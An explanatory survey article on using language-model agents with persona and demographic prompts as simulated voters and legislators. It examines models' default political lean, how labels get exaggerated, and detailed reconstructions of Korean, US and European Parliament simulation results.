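# How persona and demographic prompts distort the political choices of language-model agents

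## How a language model is made to vote as someone else

Since about 2022, researchers and companies have used language models as stand-ins for voters. They give a model a short description of a person and ask how that person would vote. Thousands of these descriptions make up a simulated electorate, which costs far less than a poll and takes minutes to question. Its votes differ from real people's votes in two consistent ways. Simulated supporters of a party follow it more rigidly than real supporters do. Simulated people without a clear political side tend to vote the way the model leans when it has no assigned role, which in most tests is to the left.

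### From the next word to a vote

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. This estimate is the conditional probability p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a word or a piece of a word. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that after "Can you come", "home" is more likely than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". The program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Changing the starting text therefore changes how likely each answer is.

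Operators of chatbots use this by placing standing instructions, the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. A persona prompt is text, in the system prompt or in the question itself, that tells the model to answer as a described person. When researchers build the description from attributes such as age, sex, region and education, the practice goes by the name of demographic conditioning. An agent is one run of the model acting as one such person and making a choice. Here is an invented persona prompt for a voter:

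> You are a 46-year-old woman living in a suburb in Ohio. You finished high school, you are married and you work in a shop. Politically you are a moderate. Today is the presidential election. Which candidate do you vote for? Answer with one name only.

Those lines don't determine her vote. Her age, job and schooling make some choices slightly more likely, and "moderate" rules out almost nothing, but the model still has to return a name.

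Argyle and colleagues gave the method its early form and called it silicon sampling. They started from real people, the respondents of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, in 2012, 2016 and 2020. They turned each respondent's answers on race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other matters into a first-person backstory. Then they had GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, complete a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". The logic fits in one line:

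P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

Here V is a vote and B is a backstory. The survey supplies P(B), the mix of people in the electorate, so it matters little that some groups write more of the internet than others. The model supplies only P(V | B), the probability that a person with that backstory casts a given vote, so the method's accuracy depends on how well the model estimates this term.

GPT-3's vote totals were close to the survey's. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the survey's respondents, and gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016 (against 47.7%) and 47.2% in 2020 (against 41.2%). Its accuracy for individuals depended heavily on how partisan they were. For strong partisans, the simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time in all three years. For independents who lean to neither party, it matched 59%, 62% and 53% of the time, where a coin toss would give about 50%. Argyle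 and colleagues reply that such people are hard for anyone to predict, because they are the least interested in politics and the least likely to vote. That is a fair point, but the backstories stated party and ideology, so a strong partisan's vote could be guessed without a language model, and a simulation would be worth having only for everyone else.

### Who runs such simulations

Simulating a survey is attractive because it is cheap and fast. A real survey can take months and thousands of dollars, while a simulated one takes minutes and a few paid calls to a model, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) puts the computing cost of a run with 5,000 agents at about 25 cents, compared with roughly $50,000 for one national telephone poll.

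Academic researchers use agents to pilot questionnaires and estimate opinion. For example, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of producing simulated samples with OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The quick way did at least as well as the slow one, but both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

FlockVote, a system that Kang describes, forecast the 2024 US presidential election by giving agents detailed profiles of swing-state voters and information on the candidates' policies, then adding up their votes.

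Companies also use the method, though the published evidence so far is better for shopping than for politics. In 2025 the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive compared simulated answers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about personal-care products. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the simulation reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own. In politics, a commercial system called Aaru Dynamo uses census data to simulate US voters, but Kang notes that little is public about its methods or validation.

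### The default lean

A default prompt gives the model no persona and no hint of who is asking. The model's default lean is the political direction of its answers to such prompts. Researchers measure it with questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test converts agreement or disagreement with 62 statements into an economic score and a social score. The Pew Political Typology is similar but focuses on the US. Researchers also give the model ordinary survey questions that Democrats and Republicans have already answered, and count how often its answers are closer to one party's than to the other's.

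Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, applied all of these to six recent models, and every model came out left of centre on every instrument. The models stood closer to Democrats on 57–63% of 1,540 survey items, and on 75–82% of the 293 items that divide the parties most. Their answers also changed with the apparent identity of the asker, so even the default prompt is not neutral. In Germany, *Large Means Left* (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that matches voters with parties, and found a stronger left lean in larger models.

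The two studies usually cited here date from 2023 and describe models that are now several generations old. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave the Political Compass test to 14 models and found them scattered over all four quadrants. Older models of the BERT family, which fill in blanks and do not converse, were more socially conservative than the GPT series. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 survey questions. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.792 with moderates and 0.774 with liberals. A later version, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, scored 0.705 with moderates and 0.721 with liberals. Tuning shifted the closest match from moderates to liberals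 and made the model less similar to every ideological group. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

Results vary less in more recent tests. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models 46 policy questions from a large US voter survey, and the answers placed every model on the Democratic side. Several were to the left of the average strong Democrat. But when the researchers had the models vote on bills as members of Congress, most looked moderate on the main dimension that separates the parties.

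A model's political lean could come from either of two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, which yields a base model. They then tune the base model on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better.

There is experimental evidence that training text can shift a model's politics. Feng and colleagues trained two small models further on partisan news and Reddit posts, and the models moved toward the leaning of the material, though mostly not far. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six training sets and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all of them, with ratios ranging from 1.66 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the documents correlated strongly with the models' answers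 (0.88 on average), though Ceron and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Most of the base models already showed the pattern.

Aldahoul and colleagues attribute models' political leanings mainly to tuning. They compared the base and tuned versions of three models and found the base versions mostly near the political centre and the tuned ones close to strong Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues had noticed earlier that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best were similar to the workers who, according to OpenAI, had rated answers for the company. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data, which counts against the simple explanation that models copy the politics of the texts used to tune them.

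The two accounts can be reconciled if the training text gives models a faint lean that tuning then strengthens and makes consistent. The lean would be hard to see in base models because they follow instructions badly and answer erratically, and erratic answers average out near the middle of any scale. This is the most plausible explanation at present, but nobody has confirmed it by retraining a large current model on politically balanced text.

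Model-based voters don't always drift left. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the questionnaire answers of 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates. On average, the agents ended up more conservative than the candidates they copied.

### Two distortions in one electorate

In label exaggeration, agents whose prompt names a party or an ideology follow that label more uniformly than real people with the same label do, which pushes the agents toward the political extremes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in agents' answers as in those of real Americans. Chen and colleagues found that political leaning accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but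 up to 67% in the models they tested.

Default filling affects agents whose prompt contains little about politics, or only the word "moderate". The description barely changes the odds of each choice, so the model's own lean determines the vote. The voter test by Aldahoul and colleagues is a nearly pure example, because its prompt told the model to pretend to be a US voter and gave no other detail. None of the 43 models leaned Republican.

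Even a small lean can produce a lopsided vote. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they gave the same persona the same survey question 50 times, the answer never varied in 57% of cases. Raising the temperature, the setting that adds randomness, cannot fix this because some tasks would need a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

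What follows is an inference, because Jang and colleagues did not study moderate voters. Suppose a model's odds for the woman in Ohio are 55 to 45 in favour of the progressive candidate. If the model always returns the likelier answer, all 100 of 100 such agents will vote progressive, whereas in a faithful simulation only 55 would. This may partly explain why 97% of moderate agents voted progressive in Kang's simulated Korean elections before the prompt was rewritten. The same mechanism would turn a party's 90% loyalty into 100%. It cannot be the whole cause of label exaggeration, because Bang and colleagues found the exaggeration even where they drew answers in proportion to the model's probabilities.

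Both distortions can therefore occur in one simulation, on different agents. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Size | Real people voting progressive | Agents voting progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| Moderates | 400 | 200 | 380 |
| Progressives | 300 | 270 | 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 680 |

The usual measure of this distortion is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between each candidate's simulated and actual vote share. In this race, the simulation gives the progressive 68% instead of 50% and the conservative 32% instead of 50%. Both gaps are 18 points, so the mean absolute error is 18 points.

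All 18 points come from the moderates. The simulated conservatives and progressives are exaggerated too, but the 30 votes lost on one side and the 30 gained on the other cancel out in the total. A low error therefore doesn't prove that the agents vote like real people. It doesn't guarantee the right winner either. If a candidate won a two-way race with 51% and the simulation gives her 49%, it is off by only 2 points but predicts that her opponent wins.

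The table also shows why "progressive", which describes a voter's political direction, is a different claim from "extreme", which describes distance from the centre. The simulated conservatives are more extreme than real ones but not progressive. Nearly all the simulated moderates vote progressive, but voting for a centre-left candidate doesn't make a voter radical. A researcher would have to ask them about policy to show that they hold extreme views.

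### Who counts as a moderate

The table is based on the assumption that real moderates split evenly, but whether they do depends on what kind of moderates they are. Aldahoul and colleagues describe several kinds. Some hold middling opinions on most issues. Others hold strong opinions that point in opposite directions, such as support for both a higher minimum wage and much stricter immigration rules, and these average out to the centre. Others have hardly any opinions. Political scientists dispute which kind is most common. One group concluded that most apparent moderates really are centrists. Another has argued that this result is an artefact of the statistical model used, and that most US voters are better described as holding a mix of strong, conflicting views.

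A prompt that describes a voter only as "moderate" gives the model no way to distinguish between people who may act differently in an election. A centrist may weigh the two candidates, a voter with conflicting views may go with whichever issue dominates the campaign, and a person without opinions may stay at home.

The share of South Koreans counted as moderates depends on how a pollster asks. In a social survey that makes everyone choose a point on a five-point scale, about a third are moderates. Gallup Korea lets people answer "don't know", and Kang gets 48% by counting those answers as moderate. Kang's rewritten prompt describes every moderate agent as supporting no party, having voted for both camps, and judging candidates on ability, economic record and scandals. That description fits an attentive swing voter, but an unknown part of the 48% only answered "don't know".

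## Simulated Korean elections and the moderate vote

The 97% figure comes from Dynamo-K, Kang's simulation of South Korean elections. Kang offers it as a way to diagnose language models, not as a replacement for polls. South Korea suits this purpose well because most of its elections are contests between two camps, the progressive Democratic Party and the conservative People Power Party or its predecessors, and because the election commission publishes certified results for every province, which can be compared with the agents' votes.

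### How the electorate is built

The 5,000 agents start as records from the 2020 census, which supply sex, age, province, education and marital status. The census doesn't cover politics, so Kang assigns each agent a political orientation based on patterns in the Korean General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. Agents also get numerical scores for political beliefs, such as how large government should be. The prompt turns these scores into words. A score below 0.3 becomes one pole ("prefers small government"), a score above 0.7 becomes the other, and anything in between becomes "neutral".

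The academic survey yields too few moderates to match Gallup Korea, so Kang rebalances the electorate to 26% conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive. The program reassigns agents from the groups that are too large, starting with the mildest, so a "conservative" agent becomes a moderate before a "very conservative" one does. It then moves each reassigned agent's belief scores 30% of the way toward the new group's average and adds a little random noise.

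This step changes who counts as a moderate. In the four regions where Kang compares the simulated electorate with the academic survey, the simulation has 8 to 20 points fewer progressives but only 2 to 4 points fewer conservatives. Many of the simulated moderates are therefore people whom the survey would have counted as mild progressives.

On election day, each agent receives its description and then a message with the candidates, their parties and some political context for its province. The model returns two or three sentences of reasoning, a candidate's name and a confidence score, and Kang tallies the names. The agents don't interact with each other, and the simulation doesn't include a campaign that could change their choices.

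The main runs use Qwen3-30B-A3B, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kang compares it with EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG trained with a large share of Korean text, and with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. All four are open models that run on one or two graphics cards, and they are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

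The six elections are the presidential races of 2017, 2022 and 2025, the National Assembly elections of 2020 and 2024, and the local elections of 2022. The winning margins range from 0.73 to 17.1 points. Two shortcuts affect the results. In the Assembly elections, agents choose between party labels ("Democratic Party candidate"), although real voters choose a named candidate in one of about 250 districts. The main 2025 run offers only two candidates, although a third, Lee Jun-seok of the Reform Party, won 8.3% of the real vote.

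### What moderates did before the rewrite

In Kang's first configuration, 97% of moderate agents voted progressive. Kang reports this as a single figure for all the elections tested at that point and doesn't print the prompt behind it. After rewriting the prompt, Kang compared it with a bare one on five of the elections, leaving out the local one, using Qwen3 and EXAONE. The bare prompt told the model to pretend to be a Korean voter, listed the voter's demographics, and asked it to choose a candidate. Across the ten combinations of model and election, an average of 82% of moderate agents voted progressive with the bare prompt and 59% with the rewritten one.

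Kang isn't consistent about what the two earlier figures measure. In the body of the study, Kang uses "vanilla" for the bare prompt that produced 82% and treats 97% as an earlier baseline. In the conclusion, Kang applies "vanilla" to the 97% and attributes the 82% to demographic conditioning alone. The first configuration probably told agents their orientation in a few words and the bare prompt left it out, though confirming this would require the original prompt. Kang says the rewrite added party cues and a fuller account of moderates to the orientation descriptions, which suggests that shorter descriptions already existed.

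The 82% average also leaves out a lot of detail, so the table gives all ten results under the bare prompt. The last column is inferred from Kang's numbers, as explained below.

| Election | Model | Moderate agents voting progressive | Mean absolute error (points) | Implied progressive share among all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | Qwen3 | 99% | 31.6 | – |
| 2017 presidential | EXAONE | 75% | 18.8 | – |
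| 2020 Assembly | Qwen3 | 100% | 46.5 | about 100% |
| 2020 Assembly | EXAONE | 99% | 44.8 | 99% |
| 2022 presidential | Qwen3 | 98% | 48.2 | 98% |
| 2022 presidential | EXAONE | 86% | 26.1 | 76–88% |
| 2024 Assembly | Qwen3 | 2% | 49.1 | 4% |
| 2024 Assembly | EXAONE | 100% | 46.4 | 99% |
| 2025 presidential | Qwen3 | 70% | 15.5 | 70% |
| 2025 presidential | EXAONE | 96% | 41.3 | 95% |

In the 2024 simulation, 98% of Qwen3's moderate voters did not vote for the progressive party. The party's average share of the moderate vote is 82% across all ten results and 91% without this one.

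The errors show that something stranger than a moderate problem is going on. In a close race between two candidates, an error near 48 points is about as large as an error can get, because it requires almost every agent to choose the same side. The overall vote can be worked out from the error. If a and c are the real shares of the progressive and the conservative, and every agent votes for one of the two, then a simulated progressive share of x that is too high gives

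mean absolute error = [(x − a) + (c − (100 − x))] / 2

and therefore

x = mean absolute error + (100 + a − c) / 2.

For EXAONE in 2025, a is 49.4 and c is 41.2, so x is 41.3 + 54.1, or about 95%. For Qwen3 in 2024, the same sum with the parties swapped gives the conservatives 96%.

This is a reconstruction, because Kang doesn't publish the totals for the bare prompt. It puts Qwen3 in 2020 at slightly over 100%, so some input must differ a little from the published one. The range for EXAONE in 2022 depends on whether the average includes a minor candidate. The method can't handle the 2017 race because it had five candidates.

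Even so, in nearly every row, the share of *all* agents voting progressive is almost the same as the share of *moderate* agents doing so. That could not happen if conservative agents had voted conservative, because they make up 26% of the electorate and the progressive total could not have passed 74%. Under the bare prompt, that total reached 95% or more in five of the eight cases where it can be estimated. In the 2024 run with Qwen3, many agents whom Kang had assigned to the progressive camp must also have voted conservative.

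The bare prompt apparently left out the voter's orientation, so "moderate" was only an entry in Kang's records that the model never saw. The 82% reflects how two models treat Korean voters whose politics are unknown. They give nearly all of them the same vote, usually a progressive one. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how models treat moderates in particular. The exception, Qwen3's 70% in 2025, also fits this account, because its moderates voted like everyone else.

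Kang notes that the bare prompt produced the right winner in seven of the ten runs, the same number as the rewritten prompt, and calls this being right for the wrong reason. The Democratic Party's candidate won four of the five elections, so a simulation that always produced a progressive win would have been right in eight of ten runs.

### A faint lean and a landslide

For Korean politics, a direct measurement of political lean casts doubt on the obvious explanation, which is that the models lean left and a bare prompt reveals it. *Polar* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open models on about 1,000 items drawn from American political statements and about 1,000 from Korean ones. Each item opens with a neutral phrase and offers two opposed endings, and the test records which ending the model rates as more probable. A score of −1 means the model always prefers the left-wing or progressive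 ending, and +1 means it always prefers the other.

All 38 models scored left of zero on both American economic and American social questions, but their scores on the Korean questions clustered around zero. EXAONE 4.0 32B, the model in Kang's comparison, scored −0.32 on American economic questions but 0.05 on Korean ones, meaning it preferred the right-wing ending in 52.5% of the Korean economic items. It scored −0.03 on Korean social questions. Kim and colleagues didn't test Kang's exact Qwen3 model, but a related model of similar size scored 0.00 on Korean economic questions and −0.02 on Korean social questions.

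An average near zero can hide opposing leans that cancel out. Across the 38 models, answers to Korean questions leaned right on markets (0.18 on average) and left on labour (−0.16). When Kim and colleagues translated the Korean items into English, EXAONE's economic score moved left, from 0.05 to −0.25. Kang asks whether the progressive vote depends on prompting in Korean, and this result suggests that English prompts might increase it.

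None of this comes close to the 96% or more that EXAONE's moderates gave the progressive side in 2020, 2024 and 2025. The sampling settings don't explain it either. Kang set the temperature to 0.5 in the main runs, and presumably in the bare-prompt runs too. At temperature T, the program raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which turns a lean of 55 to 45 into about 60 to 40 (0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.60). To end at 98 to 2, the model must start at about 87.5 to 12.5. This calculation treats the vote as a single draw, but Kang's agents write their reasons before they name a candidate, and a few sentences in favour of one candidate could produce the rest of the skew.

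A more promising explanation is that the two tasks differ. Kim and colleagues removed politicians' names and party slogans from their items to measure policy positions, whereas a ballot consists of names. A model may show no preference between two positions on corporate tax and still strongly associate "Korean voter" with "Democratic Party" because of the way people write about Korean elections.

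Kang suggests a similar explanation for minor candidates, that models learn from text written after the election, which features the winner prominently. This can't fully explain the moderate vote, because under the bare prompt both models gave the 2022 race to Lee Jae-myung, who lost, and Qwen3 gave the 2024 election to the People Power Party, which also lost. Kang doesn't explain the 2024 result. The People Power Party held the presidency at the time and the Democratic Party had held it in 2020, so Qwen3 may have favoured the party in power, or the wording of the scenario may have influenced its choice. The published runs can't separate these possibilities, but they do show that a test of policy leanings is a poor guide to how a model will vote.

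### The arithmetic of the moderate vote

When agents do know their orientation, the damage is easier to calculate. Suppose that partisans are fully loyal: every progressive agent votes progressive and every conservative agent votes conservative. Let m be the moderate-to-progressive rate, the share of moderate agents who vote progressive. The progressive share of the total is then

P = 0.26 + 0.48m.

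With m at 0.97, P is 72.6%. In the 2022 presidential race, that would have put Lee Jae-myung almost 25 points above his actual 47.8%. The conservative wins only if P is below 50%, and because the two partisan camps are equal in size, this happens only if m is below 0.5. Kang says that the first configuration made conservative victories structurally impossible. Under the formula, a scandal, recession or strong conservative candidate could change the winner only by moving close to half of the moderate agents to the conservative.

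The formula also shows that the result still depends heavily on m after the worst of the bias has gone. A ten-point change in m moves the progressive total by 4.8 points and the gap between the candidates by 9.6. Yoon Suk Yeol beat Lee by 0.73 points in 2022. In Kang's electorate, a result that close corresponds to an m of about 49.2%, so a small change of wording that shifts the moderates by even two points can change the winner.

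Real partisans are less loyal than the formula assumes. The National Barometer Survey's *전국지표조사 통계표* (2025), a set of tables from a telephone poll of 1,001 South Koreans, shows which party people of each orientation supported in June 2025. Among conservatives, 54% supported the People Power Party and 19% the Democratic Party. Among progressives the figures were 3% and 75%. If only these two parties count, 26% of conservatives and 96% of progressives were on the Democratic side. Putting those rates into Kang's electorate gives

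P = (0.26 × 0.96) + 0.48m + (0.26 × 0.26) ≈ 0.317 + 0.48m.

Now the conservative needs m to be below 38%. The exact figure deserves little weight, because supporting a party isn't the same as voting for it, and the poll took place days after Lee Jae-myung became president, when support for a new president's party tends to be high. The direction is still informative. Conservative agents who never defect take votes away from the progressive side, while moderate agents who nearly always vote progressive add them. In an election like that of 2025, label exaggeration therefore hides part of the moderates' error, and correcting only the conservative agents would make the total less accurate.

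### How real moderates vote

A rate of 97% is clearly too high, but the right rate isn't necessarily 50%. Kang expects swing voters to split evenly, but polling suggests that this would have been wrong in 2025. Gallup Korea polled 1,004 people on 24 and 25 May 2025, about ten days before the presidential election. *Lee Jae-myung surpasses 50% in bilateral match* (Financial News, 2025) reports that 57% of moderates backed Lee Jae-myung in the full field and 61% in a two-way contest with the conservative Kim Moon-soo. The rest included undecided voters, so Lee's share among moderates who had made up their minds was probably higher.

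Against that benchmark, EXAONE's 96% in 2025 under the bare prompt is about 35 points too high, while Qwen3's 70% is 9 points too high. Qwen3's smaller error is weak evidence that it simulates moderates well, because its conservative agents seem to have voted progressive at about the same rate.

As a rough check, the formula gives a P of 55.3% when partisans are loyal and m is 0.61. In the same poll, Lee led Kim by 52% to 42% among all respondents, which also gives Lee 55.3% when undecided respondents are excluded. The exact match is partly luck, because the 61% is a share of all moderates, including undecided ones. But it shows that a lopsided moderate vote can accompany an ordinary national result, and that a simulation forced to split its moderates evenly would have underestimated Lee.

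The correct rate also depends on whom the researcher counts as moderate, and Kang's 48% includes people who only answered "don't know". In the National Barometer Survey, 35% called themselves moderate and 12% gave no answer. Moderates preferred the Democratic Party to the People Power Party by 45% to 13%. Those who gave no answer preferred it by 36% to 23%, and another 35% of them supported no party.

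Kang's rebalancing may have relabeled some progressive and conservative agents as moderates. In the region around Seoul, moderates make up 34% of the academic survey but 50% of the simulation, which has 12 points fewer progressives and 4 points fewer conservatives than the survey. Suppose that the simulation matched the survey before rebalancing, that the relabeled agents kept voting as before, and that the original moderates split evenly. Then 12 + 17, or 29, of the 50 points would go to the progressive side, a rate of 58%. In that case, an even split among the region's moderates would be a slight conservative bias, and some of the progressive votes that Kang counts as model errors may be correct votes from mislabeled agents.

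The measure fails differently for 2017, when a centrist, Ahn Cheol-soo, took 21.4% of the real vote. Many real moderates therefore had a candidate who was neither progressive nor conservative, and a simulation that split its moderates evenly between the two main camps would have been wrong about that election too.

### Flattened regions and a muted gender gap

South Korean voting is strongly regional: Jeolla, in the southwest, votes heavily for the Democratic Party, and Gyeongsang, in the southeast, favours the conservatives. Kang's agents reproduce this pattern, but too weakly. Even with the rewritten prompt, the simulated Assembly elections of 2020 and 2024 understated the Democratic Party's vote in South Jeolla by 29 to 32 points and the conservatives' vote in Daegu, the largest city in their southeastern heartland, by 25 to 28 points. These figures are averages over the four models.

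The agents follow their ideology too closely and their region not closely enough, which is the opposite of label exaggeration. Kang's descriptions of the agents make both errors likely. A conservative in Jeolla gets the same description of conservative politics as a conservative in Daegu, including a sentence about feeling warmly toward the People Power Party. Real conservatives in Jeolla seem to behave differently. In the academic survey, 16% of the region's people are conservative, yet in the National Barometer Survey only 1% of respondents there supported the People Power Party and 78% supported the Democrats. The poll included only 97 people from the region, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain.

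The rebalancing further reduces Jeolla's progressive lean before any model votes. In the academic survey, 56% of the region's people are progressive and 28% are moderate. In the simulation, 36% are progressive and 50% are moderate. If partisans voted for their own side and moderates split evenly, the progressive side would get 70% with the survey's mix and 61% with the simulation's, a nine-point drop due only to relabelling.

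The same calculation for Gyeongsang gives the conservatives 54% with the survey's mix and 56% with the simulation's, so relabelling can't explain the shortfall in Daegu. The even split among moderates is a likelier cause. In Daegu and the surrounding province, the National Barometer Survey found twice as much support for the People Power Party (46%) as for the Democrats (23%). Real moderates there presumably share some of that preference, which the prompt omits by describing every moderate in the country as open to both sides.

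The main model, Qwen3, gave the conservatives 3 to 5 points too much in the national totals for both Assembly elections. Kang attributes this to the regional errors, because Gyeongsang has more voters than Jeolla. That reasoning seems backwards, since underestimating conservatives in the larger region should tilt the national total toward the progressives. The rebalancing is a better explanation because it removed far more progressives than conservatives from the electorate, but it can't be the only cause, as not every model made the same mistake.

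The difference between young men and young women shrinks even more in the simulations. Kang compares them with the three main broadcasters' exit polls of about 80,000 voters. In the 2022 exit poll, support for Yoon was 24.9 points higher among men in their twenties than among women of the same age. The two models that performed best in that race, Qwen3 and EXAONE, produced gaps of 6.0 to 6.8 points, about a quarter of the gap in the exit poll.

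Correlation, a common measure of accuracy, does not show that the simulated gap between young men and young women is too small. Across 36 combinations of age group, sex and candidate, the simulated shares for 2022 correlated with the exit poll at 0.92 for Qwen3 and 0.93 for EXAONE, where 1 is the maximum. But correlation mainly reflects whether high values go with high values, so it would not fall if every difference between groups shrank to a quarter of its size around the same average. The national total would not reveal the problem either, since too few votes for Yoon from young men and too many from young women largely cancel out.

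Kang doesn't establish at which step the gap between young men's and women's votes disappears. The survey may assign the two groups similar political orientations, leaving the word for their sex as the only difference between their prompts. Or the model may receive different orientations and still give the two groups similar votes. Comparing the young agents' orientations with their votes would show which explanation is right.

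The 2025 election was a harder test. Support for Lee Jae-myung was around 70% among both men and women in their forties and fifties and lowest among men in their twenties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Analysis of Exit Polls by Major Broadcasters in the 21st Presidential Election* (2025). Lee Jun-seok led among these young men with 37.2% of their vote, but took only 10.3% among women of the same age. Kang reports that the simulations again got the direction right and the size wrong. The main 2025 run could not have got the size right, because Lee Jun-seok was not on the ballot.

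## Other simulated elections, parliaments and debates

Kang's simulations drew each voter's description from a census and a survey and used the model only to choose the vote. In many other simulations, a model writes the description too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, call free-form biographies the most common way for industry to produce personas in bulk. When they tested the method on the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, the simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more about the voters.

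### When a model writes the voters

The personas came in four levels of detail. The simplest had only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without using a model. At the second level, a model added facts such as income, education and occupation, mostly from fixed lists. At the third, it added personality scores, habits, religion, ideology and party. At the fourth, it received the census facts and wrote a free-form biography. Six open models produced about a million personas, 1,000 per state for each type.

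Li and colleagues map one run in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes. The least detailed personas came closest to the actual 2024 result. As the model added more to the personas, the results shifted toward the Democrats until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same shift. It persisted when one model wrote the personas and another voted, and when prompts asked for neutrality. The one exception was the Chinese model Yi-34B, which leaned clearly to the right.

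Argyle and colleagues took their backstories from a survey, so the model's political lean could affect only the votes. When a model also writes the backstories, its lean can bias the result through both the backstories and the votes.

The census gives the age, sex, race and state of the 46-year-old woman in Ohio, and real women who fit that description vote both ways. At the third level, the model must fill in a form with empty fields for ideology and party. Models tend to repeat the most likely answer, so a slight preference for "Democrat" can put that word on most of the forms. At the fourth level, the model has no form to fill in, but it invents hobbies and opinions that have political associations. A new run then receives the biography and an instruction to answer faithfully as this person. The biography doesn't distinguish census details from invented ones, so the model treats an invented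 weekend at a community garden as evidence about her vote.

A modest bias in the biographies and another in the voting can together produce a landslide. Suppose that 50 of 100 such women really vote Democratic. The model writes left-sounding biographies for 70 of them, and the voting run picks the Democrat for 95% of those 70 and for 20% of the other 30. The Democrat then gets 66.5 + 6, or about 73 votes.

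Li and colleagues attribute the drift to the tone of the biographies. With each level, the text became more positive and subjective, with words like "proud", "love" and "community" and hardly any mention of hardship. Tone may explain part of the drift, but a cheerful biography can also be conservative, and "family" and "heritage" would suit many Republicans. Their analysis covers tone and vocabulary. Counting the party labels that the models wrote at the third level and comparing them with real party support in each state would show more directly how much of the drift arises before the simulated vote.

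A label written by a model can also reduce the lean. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) had a model rate each synthetic voter from very liberal to very conservative, then added that label to the prompt when the model voted as that person. For the 2024 election, this cut GPT-4o's bias toward the Democrats from about 26 points to 3. It cut the bias of Llama 3.1 70B, which Li and colleagues used for their map, from 10 points to 5. Yu and colleagues showed the model both parties' programmes and asked for one point on a scale, while Li and colleagues asked it to write a whole life story, so the type of detail seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

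### Voting as a member of the European Parliament

Simulations of legislators can be tested more strictly than simulations of voters because legislators' individual votes are public. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 710 members in 47 votes from 2024 and compared the results with 27,770 real decisions. The prompt named the member and listed age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. It also included speeches about the proposal by the groups' representatives, in random order and with the names of people and parties removed. The model answered "for", "against" or "abstention".

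The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision P (how many of the predicted "for" votes were right) and recall R (how many of the real "for" votes the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The weighted score averages the F1 scores for the three answers, weighting each by how common that answer is. About 77% of the real votes were "for". A program that always answered "for" would have a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.87 for that answer and zero for the other two. Its weighted score would be 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. Kreutner and colleagues report 0.666 for this baseline.

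In a tougher baseline, a small model judged whether each group's spokesperson had sounded positive, and every member of the group got the matching vote. This scored 0.762, so simulating hundreds of individuals added only about 0.03. The comparison slightly favours the baseline because it used the speaker's group, while the agents saw anonymous speeches.

The table compares the always-"for" program with the best personas. The last column shows p, the share of each group's votes that were "for", reconstructed by solving for p in the program's score, 2p² / (1 + p).

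| Group, from left to right | Always "for" | Best Llama 3.1 70B personas | Implied share of real votes "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.711 | 66% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.924 | 94% |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.867 | 84% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 0.901 | 0.900 | 93% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.804 | 84% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.592 | 45% |
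| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.135 | 0.529 | 30% |

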